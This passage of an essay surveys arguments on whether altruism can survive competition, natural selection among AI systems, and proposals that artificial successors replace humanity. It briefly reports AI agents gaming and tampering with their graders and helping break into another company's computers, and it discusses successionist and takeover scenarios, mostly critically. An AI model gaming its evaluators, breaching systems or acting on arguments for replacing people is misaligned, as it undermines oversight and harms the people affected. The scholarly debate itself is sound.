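His objection to the premise about influence is less convincing. He argued that thoughtful people who care about the long term will hesitate to do anything drastic, because they know how badly it could turn out and how uncertain their own values are. He thought short-sighted people have fewer scruples, and cited Donald Trump, whose withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement could have had large long-term effects. But changing the future is different from steering it, and reckless people may ruin the altruists' plans without making later generations any more like themselves.

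Even where Crawford's argument succeeds, it doesn't support the old fear that selfishness must win. His fanatics, like Christiano's altruists and Darwin's bees, make sacrifices for something that will outlive them. If selection does reward patience, people who value kindness have more to fear from devoted successors with a cruel or narrow cause than from selfish ones.

### Agents that value growth itself

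Christiano later named the idea behind his argument the *strategy-stealing assumption*, a term he borrowed from game theory. The assumption is that agents with good values can copy any competitor's strategy and so suffer no inherent disadvantage. In a July 2025 talk in San Francisco, Joe Carlsmith asked whether goodness can compete and looked for cases where the assumption fails.

Carlsmith first separated labour from the values that direct it and from the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their sleeping children, the guard does the labour, the parents' love directs it, and the children are what they love. He thought that human workers would eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive with machines. Human values could survive this if the machines' work served those values, as the valley's founders could let more efficient neighbours run their farms while the founders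 spent the profits on orphans.

He then distinguished two ways in which competition can destroy value. In an arms race, both countries would rather have fewer weapons and spend the money on something else, but neither dares to stop alone. Both would gain from an agreement, so coordination can in principle solve the problem, however hard it is to arrange. The same is true of colonists who use up resources racing one another when all would prefer to go slower.

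Coordination doesn't help against an agent that wants growth and consumption for their own sake. Carlsmith called such agents "locusts", borrowing Shulman's word, though he later regretted it because it made them sound like pests. Suppose that burning a whole galaxy for fuel makes the journey to the next one 1 per cent faster. An agent that wants to fill galaxies with happy people or paperclips would want its rivals to agree that none of them will do this. A locust has no interest in such an agreement, because it doesn't want the galaxy for anything else.

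A 1 per cent advantage in speed is enough to matter. If two waves of colonists advance in steps of equal length, the faster wave completes 101 steps while the slower completes 100, and it can then start to take places that the slower wave would have reached next. If each step is 5 million light years, a race across 10 billion light years has 2,000 steps, and the faster wave finishes 20 steps ahead. With Shulman's penalty of a trillionth, the slower wave would not fall even one step behind over that distance.

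Shulman, who had also considered the burning of galaxies, expected the Eudaimonians to burn some early on, since each could help them win many more, and to stop near the end, when few were left to win. This narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because an agent that wants to use what it wins will always stop burning sooner than one that doesn't. How much that matters depends on physics nobody knows well. One reader of Carlsmith's talk thought it about 80 per cent likely that whoever settled a place first could defend it with few resources, and so expected unrestrained locusts to destroy only about a fifth of the possible value. Carlsmith was struck by how confident people were about war in space.

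The strategy-stealing assumption can also fail for more ordinary reasons. Good people may refuse to lie or steal while their rivals do both. The winning strategy may itself cause terrible suffering, and people who care about human beings have frail bodies to protect. Some values may spread more easily by persuasion than others, and people who never stop to reflect can act sooner. Carlsmith admitted that choosing the rival values himself made his argument easier. It would be astonishing if no possible set of values had any advantage over ours, so the important question is whether competition will actually produce the dangerous ones. But he saw a steady pressure in that direction, because anyone who starts to value power for its own sake may gain a slight advantage.

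Carlsmith concluded that the assumption may well be false in important ways and that the best futures probably require some limits on competition, though such limits also frightened him. He was less sure that a world of locusts would be worthless. They would have to build spaceships and outwit one another, so they would be highly intelligent and would keep learning. Consciousness might come with any mind that can model itself and its surroundings, in which case competition could not remove it. Such a world might also be as varied as an ecosystem, and he suggested that people might see it as they now see nature, which some admire and others find horrifying.

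He was more doubtful about pleasure, and he offered little reassurance about kindness. He said cooperation may be advantageous, but people often aren't nice to the weak. An argument that consciousness would survive therefore doesn't show that anyone would still help a stranger.

### Whether competition made people kind

Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) is the best-known popular statement of the fear of competition. In it, the god Moloch stands for systems that make everyone sacrifice what they value to keep up. In one example, rats on a fertile island spend their spare time making art. When the island fills up, a sect that gives up art to look for food survives slightly better, and after some generations no artists are left.

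The AI researcher Beren Millidge answered Alexander in a December 2025 keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop, arguing that harsh competition produced human values. Cooperative groups defeat others, as in Darwin's account of tribes, and Millidge traced affection, loyalty and the anger that makes people punish cheats to this process. Competition also doesn't always leave a single winner. Many kinds of plankton survive despite competing fiercely for much the same sunlight, partly because other species gain by specialising against whichever becomes most common.

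Millidge listed the conditions under which cooperative values evolve. Nobody can be much more powerful than everyone else combined, and people must be able to gain by working together. They must meet repeatedly, remember how others behaved and be able to communicate. They must also be bad at calculation, because a mind that could always work out when theft would benefit it would not need the rule "never steal". Millidge thought artificial minds might not meet several of these conditions, for instance if the gaps in power between them became very large.

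The argument is a good answer to the claim that competition must destroy everything people care about, but it gives less reason to expect altruism to survive. The valley meets Millidge's conditions fairly well, and its indifferent families do cooperate, but under his mechanism they have no reason to help people who can offer nothing in return. Humans have learned to cooperate with one another on an enormous scale while treating most other animals as they please, which suggests how a much more powerful successor might treat us.

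### Selection among artificial minds

Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argued that evolution would make artificial minds selfish whatever their makers intended. Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, used the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. Artificial minds meet all three because companies build many different systems and base new versions on old ones, and customers and competitors copy whatever works best.

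Hendrycks expected selfish systems to spread fastest. If one company tells its system never to break the law and another tells its system not to get caught, the second system has more options and will sometimes earn more. He compared selfish systems to lions that kill other males' cubs. A gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear among such lions.

Hendrycks used "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system at others' expense, regardless of what the system wants or whether it wants anything. He considered it often selfish for a system to take over a task and leave a person without a job, so even a tractor can be selfish by his definition. His argument is therefore about evolutionary altruism, and it provides little direct evidence about whether such systems would care about anyone.

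In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that Hendrycks's three conditions hold but deny that they lead to selfishness. They point out that dogs and cattle meet the same conditions, but breeders select them for docility, and fierce competition between breeders can produce gentler animals. Engineers likewise choose which systems to copy, and they can foresee some effects of a change, borrow ideas from competitors and redesign a system from scratch. This makes AI development less like evolution in the wild. Boudry and Friederich do agree that artificial minds would be a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

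*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that people select artificial minds for being useful, and that this makes the minds the opposite of selfish. On this view, flattery is the more likely danger, because a system that always agrees with its users will confirm their delusions.

Both replies assume that people can tell a useful system from one that only seems useful. Hendrycks had warned that seeming useful would also help a system spread. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) studies a model in which programs design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each line receives. In the model, when deceiving people raises a program's score beyond its real usefulness, both usefulness and deception evolve. Harris suggested scoring programs by objective tests rather than human judgement.

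Harris's model also gives some support to Christiano. A line's long-run success depends on how well its descendants do over many generations, not on its immediate score. For example, a program that doubles its numbers once, but whose descendants only replace themselves, has two copies after ten generations. A program that grows by half every generation has about 58. Selection therefore favors programs that produce successful successors, whether or not they care about those successors or anyone else.

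In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (November 2026), the economist Andrew Lo and his colleague Chaoyi Zhao found that general gratitude isn't enough for selection to favour artificial minds that help people. If helpful systems make humanity richer and humanity then supports all systems equally, the unhelpful ones gain just as much without making the sacrifice that helping requires. Kind people in a merged population face the same problem. Helpfulness spreads only if people direct their support towards the systems that helped them. Lo and Zhao compare the accuracy of this targeting to relatedness in Hamilton's rule.

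They identified one way targeted support could work. Copies of a system share software and equipment, so one fault can disable them all, and people then choose which copies to restore. Suppose that in nine periods out of ten a self-directed copy leaves 2 successors and a helpful one leaves 1.6. In the tenth period every copy fails, and people restore only the helpful ones. A wholly self-directed line multiplies 512-fold and then dies out. Over the ten periods, a wholly helpful line multiplies about 69-fold, and a line that is half and half about 99-fold. Selection therefore favours a mixture, because the helpful copies keep the line from dying out.

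This advantage disappears once the systems can repair themselves. If half of the self-directed copies recover without human help, the wholly self-directed line multiplies 256-fold and beats both of the others. Lo and Zhao also found that selection may work against people who take the trouble to reward the right systems, because the effort burdens them but benefits everyone else, and that even if some helpfulness survives, it may be too little to keep humanity alive.

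People may also reward the wrong behavior when they control which systems spread. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 artificial agents put much of their activity into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them helped break into another company's computers. Domesticated animals have never been able to do anything like this to their breeders, so Boudry and Friederich's comparison becomes less reassuring as the systems become more capable. Hendrycks has not shown that selfishness must win, but his critics' optimism depends on human supervision that may not last.

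### Selfishness, income and children today

Researchers can at least check whether selfish people now have higher incomes or more children. Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues (2018) did this in *Generosity pays*, using European and American data. They defined unselfishness as wanting to help others because one cares about their welfare, which is close to psychological altruism. They measured it by asking people how important they thought it was to help others, and how often and how much they gave money or time.

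Two of the studies looked at people at a single point in time, and two followed the same people over several years. Unselfish people tended to have more children and higher incomes. The latter two studies are more informative because people who were more generous at the start tended to gain more income and have more children later. Even if a high income makes people generous, that would not explain these later gains.

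The cause remains unknown. Eriksson told PsyPost that unselfish people may do better because they build stronger relationships, but that the data could not test this idea. Or a cheerful temperament might lead people both to help others and to marry. Brent Simpson, a co-author, said it is debatable how unselfish having more children is (Medical Xpress, 2018). The researchers didn't know whether the pattern holds in other parts of the world.

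Still, the result contradicts the assumption behind the valley, where kindness leaves a couple with about a tenth fewer children than they could have had. In modern Europe and America, people who help others in ordinary ways seem to have larger families. But much of the help people report probably goes to friends and colleagues, who may return it. The studies don't show that people who make sacrifices for strangers have more children.

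Other values connected with fairness may be at a disadvantage. *Demographic processes constrain global growth in gender egalitarianism* reports that people who believe in equality between men and women tend to have fewer children, and that parents pass on their attitudes through both upbringing and genes. *Political Attitude and Fertility* found in American survey data that more conservative people had more children. Moderates had about 17 per cent more children than people who called themselves extremely liberal, after allowing for age, sex, education, income and attendance at religious services. Tom Vogl and Jeremy Freese found a similar pattern in American attitudes to abortion and same-sex marriage.

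These attitudes don't measure altruism, since conservatives and liberals can both be kind, but they show that birth rates are only one influence on a society's values. American support for same-sex marriage rose steeply even though its opponents had larger families, because millions of people changed their minds.

Even if present-day figures measured altruism perfectly, they could not settle the long run, because a difference in fertility too small for almost any study to detect could decide the outcome. Suppose selfish people had 2.02 children on average and unselfish people had 2, and that children always took after their parents. The selfish would grow from 1% to 50% of the population in about 460 generations, or 11,500 years. If the number of children per person has a standard deviation of about 1.5, a survey would need roughly 90,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting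 the difference.

Conditions will also change over such a period. A comment on *Moloch and the Pareto optimal frontier*, a post about competition and progress, suggests that competitiveness and human values may improve together at first and diverge only when technology approaches its limits. Even if free and friendly societies prosper for centuries, that would not show that they would prosper under those later conditions. If generous people do well today because they have better friends and happier marriages, the finding is weak evidence about minds that reproduce by copying themselves and need neither friends nor marriage.

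## Whether successors should be judged by the lives they lead, 2017 to 2026

Minds that copy themselves and need neither friends nor marriage might still be very happy. A consequentialist may therefore ask why it matters whether they care about one another or resemble us. The philosopher Derek Shiller went further in 2017, arguing that people should arrange for happier beings to replace them. His paper, *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, is the most direct consequentialist case against preserving humanity for its own sake.

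### Shiller's argument

Shiller's reasoning comes to this:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way, including consciousness and the ability to love.
2. Designers will find it fairly easy to leave out what spoils human lives, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody could satisfy. The resulting lives will be much better than ours and use fewer resources.
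3. When people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who those generations are.
4. Humanity could die out gradually and in comfort, at a low cost to the people alive at the time.
5. People should therefore let humanity die out and give its resources to artificial successors.

Shiller claimed only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing", and he left open whether humanity would do wrong by refusing. He ruled out force and suicide. Each human generation would be much smaller than the last, though anyone who wanted children could still have them, and the final people would have artificial companions.

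Suppose the land that supports 1,000 people, each with a well-being of 50, could support 3,000 artificial people, each with a well-being of 90. Total well-being would rise from 50,000 to 270,000 and the average from 50 to 90. Replacement looks better whether we want as much well-being as possible or want whoever exists to be as well off as possible, and Shiller did not choose between these aims.

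However, the successors he describes are neither selfish nor amoral. He expected designers to make them "deeply caring, loyal, respectful", and he listed callousness among the human faults they would lack. His argument therefore supports replacing human beings but keeping their altruism, or even improving it. The valley's founders might accept this, since the new inhabitants would stop for a stranger in the road. The argument would support a selfish successor only with the added claim that its life would be just as good without the caring.

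### Whether designers could deliver such lives

In *Consciousness and Competition*, a ForeCast interview, Joe Carlsmith defended the possibility of conscious machines with a thought experiment. Suppose your brain turned out to be a computer made of gold, and engineers moved its program, piece by piece, to one made of silver. You would behave as before and still insist that you were conscious. Nothing in the program detects which metal it runs on, so it would be strange if the change had made you wrong.

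Real brains may not allow such a swap. Cells get their energy from a molecule called ATP, and the rest of the brain may depend so closely on ATP's properties that no other molecule could replace it. Carlsmith thinks this complicates the argument but doesn't show that only living tissue can be conscious. Even if conscious machines are possible, the ones people build may not be conscious.

Shiller replied that doubting machine consciousness doesn't answer the moral question. The doubt still matters, because people can't undo their own extinction. Suppose the 3,000 successors in the example above have only a one in five chance of being conscious. Their expected total well-being is then 54,000, which is still more than 50,000. Someone who simply maximised expected well-being would therefore accept a four in five chance of leaving the land to machines that feel nothing, which is the uninhabited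 society Bostrom feared. Even that person should usually prefer to wait and learn more, if replacement would still be possible later.

Shiller also assumed that designers could choose their creations' traits. If some imperfections give life depth, he wrote, designers could include them, even gambling problems and neurotic insecurity in love. He was probably right that human nature is unlikely to have the best possible mixture of faults. But developers in 2026 don't have this kind of control. OpenAI found its agents trying to fool the system that graded them, and developers who can't reliably prevent such cheating can't promise that their creations won't be cruel.

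### Possible beings and present people

Shiller began with people who enrich themselves by warming the climate. Their choices also affect who meets whom, and so which children exist later. The people who suffer most from the warming might never have existed without it, so they can't say that they would otherwise have been better off, but most of us still think the polluters act wrongly. Shiller concluded that we must be comparing whole populations. If it is wrong to bring about a worse-off population for our own gain, he argued, we should also bring about a better-off one when this requires little sacrifice from us. His argument doesn't rely on possible beings having a claim on our resources, which may seem doubtful because someone who never exists can't miss anything.

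That last step is doubtful. The victims of warming will have floods and hunger to complain about, even if they are glad to be alive. If humanity declines to be replaced, later people with decent lives will have no such complaint, just as a healthy child can't blame its parents for not having a happier child instead. Shiller answered that nearly every policy harms someone in the distant future, so if harms counted and benefits didn't, people could hardly do anything. But this shows only that benefits can make up for the harms that come with them. An opponent can agree that the electricity from a dam may justify flooding some future farms and still deny that anyone has to make way for happier beings.

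The harm to present people may not be small either. If each generation were a quarter the size of the last, eight billion people would dwindle to about two people in sixteen generations. Couples would have half a child on average, so at least half of them would have none. Shiller would let people refuse, but then replacement would happen only if most of them wanted it.

Artificial descendants might make up for some of this. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that creating them could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after we die. But as with Scheffler's argument about those who come after us, people whose work depends on later generations being kind would get little comfort from indifferent ones. Present people therefore lose least from being replaced if their successors share their concern for others.

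Shiller suspected that any remaining reluctance was a bias in favour of our own species, like one in favour of our own race or sex. Cohen would have called it loyalty to something valuable. A reader of the post *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* would love to see an engineered forest with trees that are easy to climb, no mosquitoes, and bears that never attack anyone, but wouldn't want it to replace every other forest. Similarly, we can want happier beings to exist without wanting them to have everything. Shiller partly allowed for this by suggesting that a token number of humans could live on in small communities for the sake of diversity. In the valley, that would give the founders their village and leave everything else to the newcomers.

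### Two worlds with equal happiness

Two imaginary worlds have a million inhabitants each, and everyone in both has 70 units of happiness over a lifetime. In the first world, people love their friends and families and care about strangers. Affection gives each person 30 units and other pleasures give 50, while grief and worry take away 10. In the second world, nobody cares about anyone else, and each person gets 70 units from food, music and puzzles. Machines look after anyone who falls ill, so nobody suffers from neglect.

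*Hedonism* is the view that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. A hedonist has to call these worlds equally good, and would prefer the world without concern for others if its inhabitants had 71 units each. Most hedonists value kindness because it usually makes people happier, but in this example it doesn't.

If love has final value, the world with mutual concern is better. Suppose loving and being loved is worth 30 units to each person, beyond the pleasure it brings. A life there is then worth 100, and people in the selfish world would have to be about 43 per cent happier for their lives to be worth as much. They could never be happy enough if no amount of pleasure can make up for a life without love.

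It is less clear whether the selfish world could be just. Machines could give everyone an equal share, and that distribution might be fair even if nobody cared about fairness. But if a neighbour's share stopped arriving, nobody else would think the neighbour had been wronged. Whether someone can accept this arrangement as just depends on whether they think justice is only about how shares are distributed or also requires people to recognise what they owe one another.

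On another view, a person's life goes well when they get what they want. In *Carl Shulman on the moral status of current and future AI*, Shulman supports a broad version of this view. He cares about people's wishes for their children, or to be remembered after they die, and thinks it looks arbitrary to count only wishes about one's own experience. If ten friends want Ann to recover, and she does too, her recovery fulfils eleven wishes and her death frustrates eleven. In the selfish world, either outcome affects only Ann's wish. Mutual concern therefore raises the stakes in every life, but whether it increases total welfare depends on how things turn out.

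In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky objected to the idea that it is always good for someone to want something and get it. He pointed out that if we believed this, we would be delighted to have someone make us strongly want something easy to get. Hardly anyone would agree to that, so selfish successors could be satisfied with their lives and still be missing something.

The comparison can't prove that hedonism is false. A hedonist may say that readers prefer the loving world because they can't help imagining its people as happier, regardless of the numbers given. To test this, we could ask parents whether they would give up loving their child for an equally strong pleasure of another kind. Most would refuse, though the hedonist can attribute that to attachment too.

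### Deserving sympathy and deserving to inherit

A selfish mind may have a good life and still be a bad choice to run the world. Paul Christiano drew this distinction in a 2018 essay, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, where an "unaligned" system is one that doesn't want what people want. In his view, if such a system can suffer, it deserves sympathy and people shouldn't mistreat it, but it deserves to inherit influence only if it would be good for its preferences to be fulfilled. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a commentary on the essay, compares such systems to animals. Many people think animals deserve moral consideration because they can suffer, but don't conclude that animals should govern.

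Christiano thought that in the long run a successor's preferences matter much more than its own experience, because its preferences determine what happens to everything else. He suspected that people who welcome any artificial descendant are thinking of their children. He wrote that it would be just as accurate to think of corporations, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit.

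Christiano did think that some unaligned minds could deserve to inherit. Suppose programmers simulate the Earth and let evolution run until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. They then show its inhabitants the real world and hand it over to them. Before the handover, the programmers could first test whether the inhabitants are nice enough by seeing if they would do the same for a civilisation they had simulated themselves. This test applies the golden rule, which Christiano found compelling. A selfish civilisation would fail it even if its inhabitants were happy.

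The test would be hard to carry out. One reader objected that we understand alien societies too poorly to predict what they would do, and that a civilisation willing to hand control to just anyone would be no better than a successor picked at random. Christiano strongly preferred a system that does what people want, even if people knew how to build a good unaligned successor, because it would give them time to think before doing anything irreversible.

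### Happy lives that nobody is trying to create

Even if hedonism is true and selfish successors would be happy, they would have no motive to create other happy lives unless the extra people were useful to them. In the discussion below his essay, Christiano argued that if a successor isn't aiming at something good, we shouldn't expect much good to appear by accident.

Matthew Barnett's *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) argues that human beings aren't aiming for as much well-being as possible either. Few people are utilitarians, and most spend their money on themselves and their families. When people bring other conscious creatures into existence, they usually do so to use them, for example as meat. Barnett also expects artificial minds to absorb many human ideas about value from the human writing that developers train them on. He thinks consciousness may be common in sophisticated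 minds, since it seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans. He concludes that, for someone who wants as much well-being as possible, making artificial minds share human preferences may be roughly neutral. He still favours doing so because it would protect people already alive.

This disagreement depends largely on how much more happiness comes from creating good lives on purpose than from ordinary consumption. Suppose each unit of resources spent on ordinary consumption produces 1 unit of happiness. Humans control 100 units of resources and devote one of them to creating good lives, which yields 200 units of happiness. Their total is 299, against 100 for successors who spend the same resources only on consumption. If the unit devoted to good lives yields only 2, the totals are 101 and 100, and Barnett is right that it hardly matters who is in charge. Christiano's earlier guess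 about altruists with 1 per cent of the world's resources fits the larger figure, but nobody knows the true figure.

Selfish successors could also harm others. One of Barnett's readers suggested that fear and stress might be useful in minds that work, and a selfish employer would have no reason to spare its workers from them. A hedonist judging a selfish successor must therefore consider the happiness of anyone in its power as well as its own. The two worlds above avoided this problem only because nobody there had power over anyone else.

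Another reader argued that people should keep control for now, since they could always create a different kind of successor later. Barnett answered that the present generation will die and be replaced in any case, so this argument assumes human values are special. But kind humans might later decide to make way for happier beings, whereas successors who cared only about themselves would have no reason to make way for anyone.

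### Those who welcome replacement

The roboticist Hans Moravec welcomed artificial successors in *Mind Children* (1988). Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as writing that our genes, after four billion years of competing with one another, "have finally outsmarted themselves". He expected machines to take over from living things and thought we should be glad to see "the children of our minds" flourish.

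Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, is now the best-known defender of a similar view. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued in four steps that succession to artificial minds or augmented humans is inevitable: no government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He said succession could turn out well or badly.

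He encouraged people to feel good about it. From the point of view of the universe, he said, it is a transition from creatures that copy themselves without understanding how they work to minds that others design. It seemed to him that we can choose whether to take pride in these minds as our offspring or be horrified by them.

Sidgwick had also written of "the point of view of the universe", but he meant that everyone's happiness counts equally. Sutton was describing how new and important the change would be, and an important change can still be terrible. Like Spencer, he predicted what would happen without showing that it would be good. His claim that the change is inevitable also depends on people continuing to disagree about how to run the world. Even if they do, they may still be able to influence which kind of successor they get.

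Patel accepted the four steps but disputed the attitude. He said Nazis were human too, and we would worry about handing power to a future generation of them even if they were our descendants. He also argued that a Russian tired of the tsar in the 1900s should still have asked what kind of change the revolutionaries wanted. Patel suggested treating artificial minds as good parents treat children, teaching them to be honest and willing to refuse harmful requests, but not planning their careers. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach. Patel didn't think so, but said this doesn't stop parents from giving their children a good education.

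Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good and that change should be voluntary. But he thought it was "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go one's own way, and he expected children to have values that seem strange to their grandparents. Robin Hanson has made that last point at greater length. However, successors might not value voluntary change. If Sutton wants them to respect it, he too wants to pass on some of the values he inherited.

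According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also holds that treating powerful artificial minds as slaves would be unethical. If they are conscious, he may well be right. But Christiano's distinction applies, because freeing someone from slavery doesn't require giving them control over everyone else.

Others go further than Sutton. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a Vox article by Sigal Samuel, describes an invitation-only symposium in New York on creating a "Worthy Successor", organised by the market researcher Dan Faggella. Some who hold this view say that artificial minds could become our moral superiors, so it would be wrong to make them share human values. It may be wrong to make them share some of our values, but a moral superior would presumably be at least as concerned for others as we are, so this argument does not support a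 selfish successor.

### Replies in 2025 and 2026

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit argued that such ideas spread because people who work on artificial intelligence find its dangers painful to think about and are relieved to believe that replacement would be good. Like other debunking arguments, this gives people who find replacement appealing a reason to check their motives, but it doesn't affect whether Shiller's premises are true.

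Émile Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, complained that the label covers too few people, because many who reject replacement by machines still want "posthumans" to take over from our species, as long as these are transformed versions of themselves. This is relevant to altruism because someone's values can change even if their personal history is continuous. An uploaded person who gradually stopped caring about anyone else would be a selfish successor, even if they remembered a human childhood.

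The writer Ruxandra Teslo was more worried about people who are resigned to losing control. Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) reports a conversation with someone at a large AI company who expected a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently and hoped it would be benevolent. Teslo objected that even the optimistic versions of this future leave people little room to determine their own lives. This objection applies however happy the people are and however kind their ruler. Someone who values self-government for its own sake could therefore reject even an altruistic successor.

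In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, David Shapiro (2026) writes as a former believer. He still accepts that no law of science or engineering keeps humans superior to machines, but he rejects Faggella's claim that we have a duty to create a superior species and step aside. These positions are consistent because greater ability doesn't give anyone the right to take another's place.

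### What the public might accept

The available surveys cover only related questions. Beliefnet reports that Rasmussen and the Heartland Institute, an advocacy group, polled 1,496 likely American voters aged 18 to 39. Of these, 41 per cent supported giving an advanced AI system authority over most public policy, while 49 per cent strongly opposed it. Thirty-five per cent would let such a system control the world's largest militaries. These answers suggest that many young voters would give AI a great deal of power, but people can want a machine to govern on their behalf without wanting it to replace them.

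*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts to forecast what share of citizens, ten years after the first digital mind appeared, would believe that such minds exist. Of the 67 participants, 51 answered, and their median estimate was 60 per cent. Participants expected friendly behaviour and romantic attachments to persuade many people, and they noted that digital minds, unlike animals, could argue for their own moral status in human language. A selfish system could learn to do all of this as well as a kind one. If the forecast is right, voters may have to decide how much power to give to minds they already feel sorry for.

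## Robin Hanson's defence of changing values and the replies, 2009 to 2026

Voters who pity artificial minds may still refuse them power because those minds might not share human values. Robin Hanson, whose model of interstellar colonists ended in a race that consumed everything, thinks people worry too much about whether values are shared. In *Prefer Law To Values*, a 2009 post, he compared living among robots far more capable than us to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to offer, so they mostly need neighbours who obey the law and respect property. He argued that if the robots kept the peace with us under the same law they used among themselves, our "retirement income" could buy a comfortable life, however strange the world they made.

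This would protect people who own something. The stranger who collapses in the valley's road may have no investments, and a law against theft doesn't oblige anyone to stop. Selfish successors could therefore ignore the stranger and still be good neighbours by Hanson's standard.

### Descendants who want descendants

Hanson's *On Evolved Values* (2021) begins with the fact that selection favours creatures that act as if they wanted many descendants. Humans came to act roughly that way without having that aim, through "a big mess of opaque habits and desires" that worked in the conditions where it evolved. Yudkowsky had explained love in a similar way.

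Hanson predicted that after enough further selection our descendants, biological or artificial, will "directly and abstractly know that they simply value more descendants". In Bostrom's terms, they would be fitness-maximisers. A mind that knows it wants descendants can work out how to get them in any surroundings, whereas a desire for sex may not lead to children once contraception is available. Hanson called his prediction one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knew.

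Hanson didn't think institutions would make much difference. If mobs punish anyone who breaks their norms, selection will favour people who please mobs in order to have descendants. The same goes for a world government that decides who may reproduce. In the valley, the founders might pass a law that only households which help strangers may have more than two children. Strangers would get plenty of help, but if Hanson is right, the valley would eventually fill with people who helped only so that they could have more children, and who stopped when no inspector was watching.

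On the day he published the post, Hanson added that evolution may have many equilibria, and that at some of them the behaviour that maximises reproduction may also serve other values, though this could be hard to maintain. A direct desire to reproduce also may not always work better. Sober and Wilson argued that a parent who simply wants the child to be well has fewer ways to go wrong than one who must first calculate how each act of care would affect the number of great-grandchildren. Hanson's prediction therefore depends on minds becoming very good at such calculations, and he gave no estimate of how long that would take.

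### Whether costly altruism is a mistake

Hanson considered altruists who build a useful bridge or look for an invention to help civilisation as a whole. If doing so reduces the long-run reproduction of the genes and habits that led them to act, he argued, later generations will contain fewer people inclined to do the same. He doubted that civilisation gains on balance if people do more of these things now and their descendants do fewer.

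He also argued that altruism may still decline even when an altruist's influence seems to be growing. Someone may make the colour purple more popular, but purple will eventually decline if the other habits that led them to promote it are dying out. Kindness would decline in the same way if a founder persuaded the whole valley to be kind but people who spent their time on such persuasion had fewer successors.

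A simple calculation shows that the argument has some force. One couple helps ten strangers and raises two children, who grow up to do the same. Another couple helps only five and uses the savings to raise 2.1 children on average, who also do as their parents did. After fifteen generations, the second line helps more strangers per generation than the first, and after 27 it has helped more in total. An altruist who cares equally about strangers in every generation should prefer the second couple's policy.

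But this would persuade only an altruist. The calculation gives people who care about strangers a reason to help them in a way that lasts, as Christiano's patient altruists do, but it gives nobody a reason to care less. It also has no obvious stopping point. The second couple's children could reason the same way and halve their help again, and if every generation did this, hardly anyone would be helped.

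An act can also be right even if it leaves fewer people disposed to repeat it. A childless woman who drowns after pulling six children out of a river leaves no descendants to inherit her altruism, but she saved the children, which is what she wanted. Hanson's argument counts against her choice only if she, or others like her, would have saved more people if she had stayed on the bank. His factual premise may also be false for everyday kindness, since Eriksson and colleagues found that generous Europeans and Americans tended to have more children.

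Hanson allowed that people may care little about winning "this evolutionary game" and may prefer to use their resources to pursue their present values. He said only that they must then accept that tendencies like theirs will become rarer. Self-sacrificing altruism therefore has a downside, partly for the strangers whom future altruists would have helped, but this doesn't make it a mistake.

### Strange descendants, with or without machines

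After ChatGPT made human-level machines seem much closer, Hanson applied his view to the fear of them. *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023) argues that our descendants would not share our values even without AI. Human cultures vary enormously, and over the last 100,000 years they have changed about as fast as technology and the economy. Hanson expected both to change more than fifty times faster within about a century. People with very different values could therefore appear within our lifetimes and have more power than we do.

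Hanson also thought that people in the past would have voted against most of the changes that produced our world if they had understood what was coming. The game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases several of Hanson's debates on this in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, including one with the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz asked what an ancient person would still dislike about us after thinking it over. Hanson answered that we have abandoned their gods, talk back to our elders and put romance before duty to family. Mowshowitz replied that much ancient worship was a transaction, so a worshipper of Apollo who learned that worship brought no benefits might not mind giving it up.

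Hanson's list does not include a decline in concern for strangers, and in Mowshowitz's example, the end of slavery, such concern grew. History therefore supports the claim that values change a great deal, but it provides little evidence about how bad losing altruism would be, because the changes people have got used to were mostly of other kinds.

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), a Quillette essay, Hanson argued that artificial minds are "literally our descendants". He used "genes" to mean whatever parts of a person code for their behaviour and that of their descendants, and claimed that most of these have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Developers now give machines human traits such as friendship, laughter and respect for law because the machines have to deal with us, and Hanson expected the machines to pass these traits on to their successors. On this view, favouring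 present humans over future machines is like banning people from leaving Earth in case people in space one day outnumber those on Earth. Since nobody lives in space yet, the ban would only prevent some of our own descendants from existing.

But if descent consists in inheriting such traits, it comes in degrees. A machine that inherited our languages, contract law and taste for chess, but no concern for anyone, would not be a descendant in the way that matters to the valley's founders. Hanson also wrote that natural selection "does not approve" of favouring one's own generation. But selection doesn't approve of anything, and Moore's objection to Spencer, that "more evolved" does not mean "better", applies equally here.

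The essay is also in tension with Hanson's 2021 prediction. If selection eventually produces minds that value only descendants, they will keep love and laughter only while these are useful. In another debate, which Lantz paraphrases, Hanson told the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that love, laughter and law exist for functional reasons, so some version of them will probably last. This is plausible for affection between partners who need each other, but much less so for help to a stranger who can never repay it.

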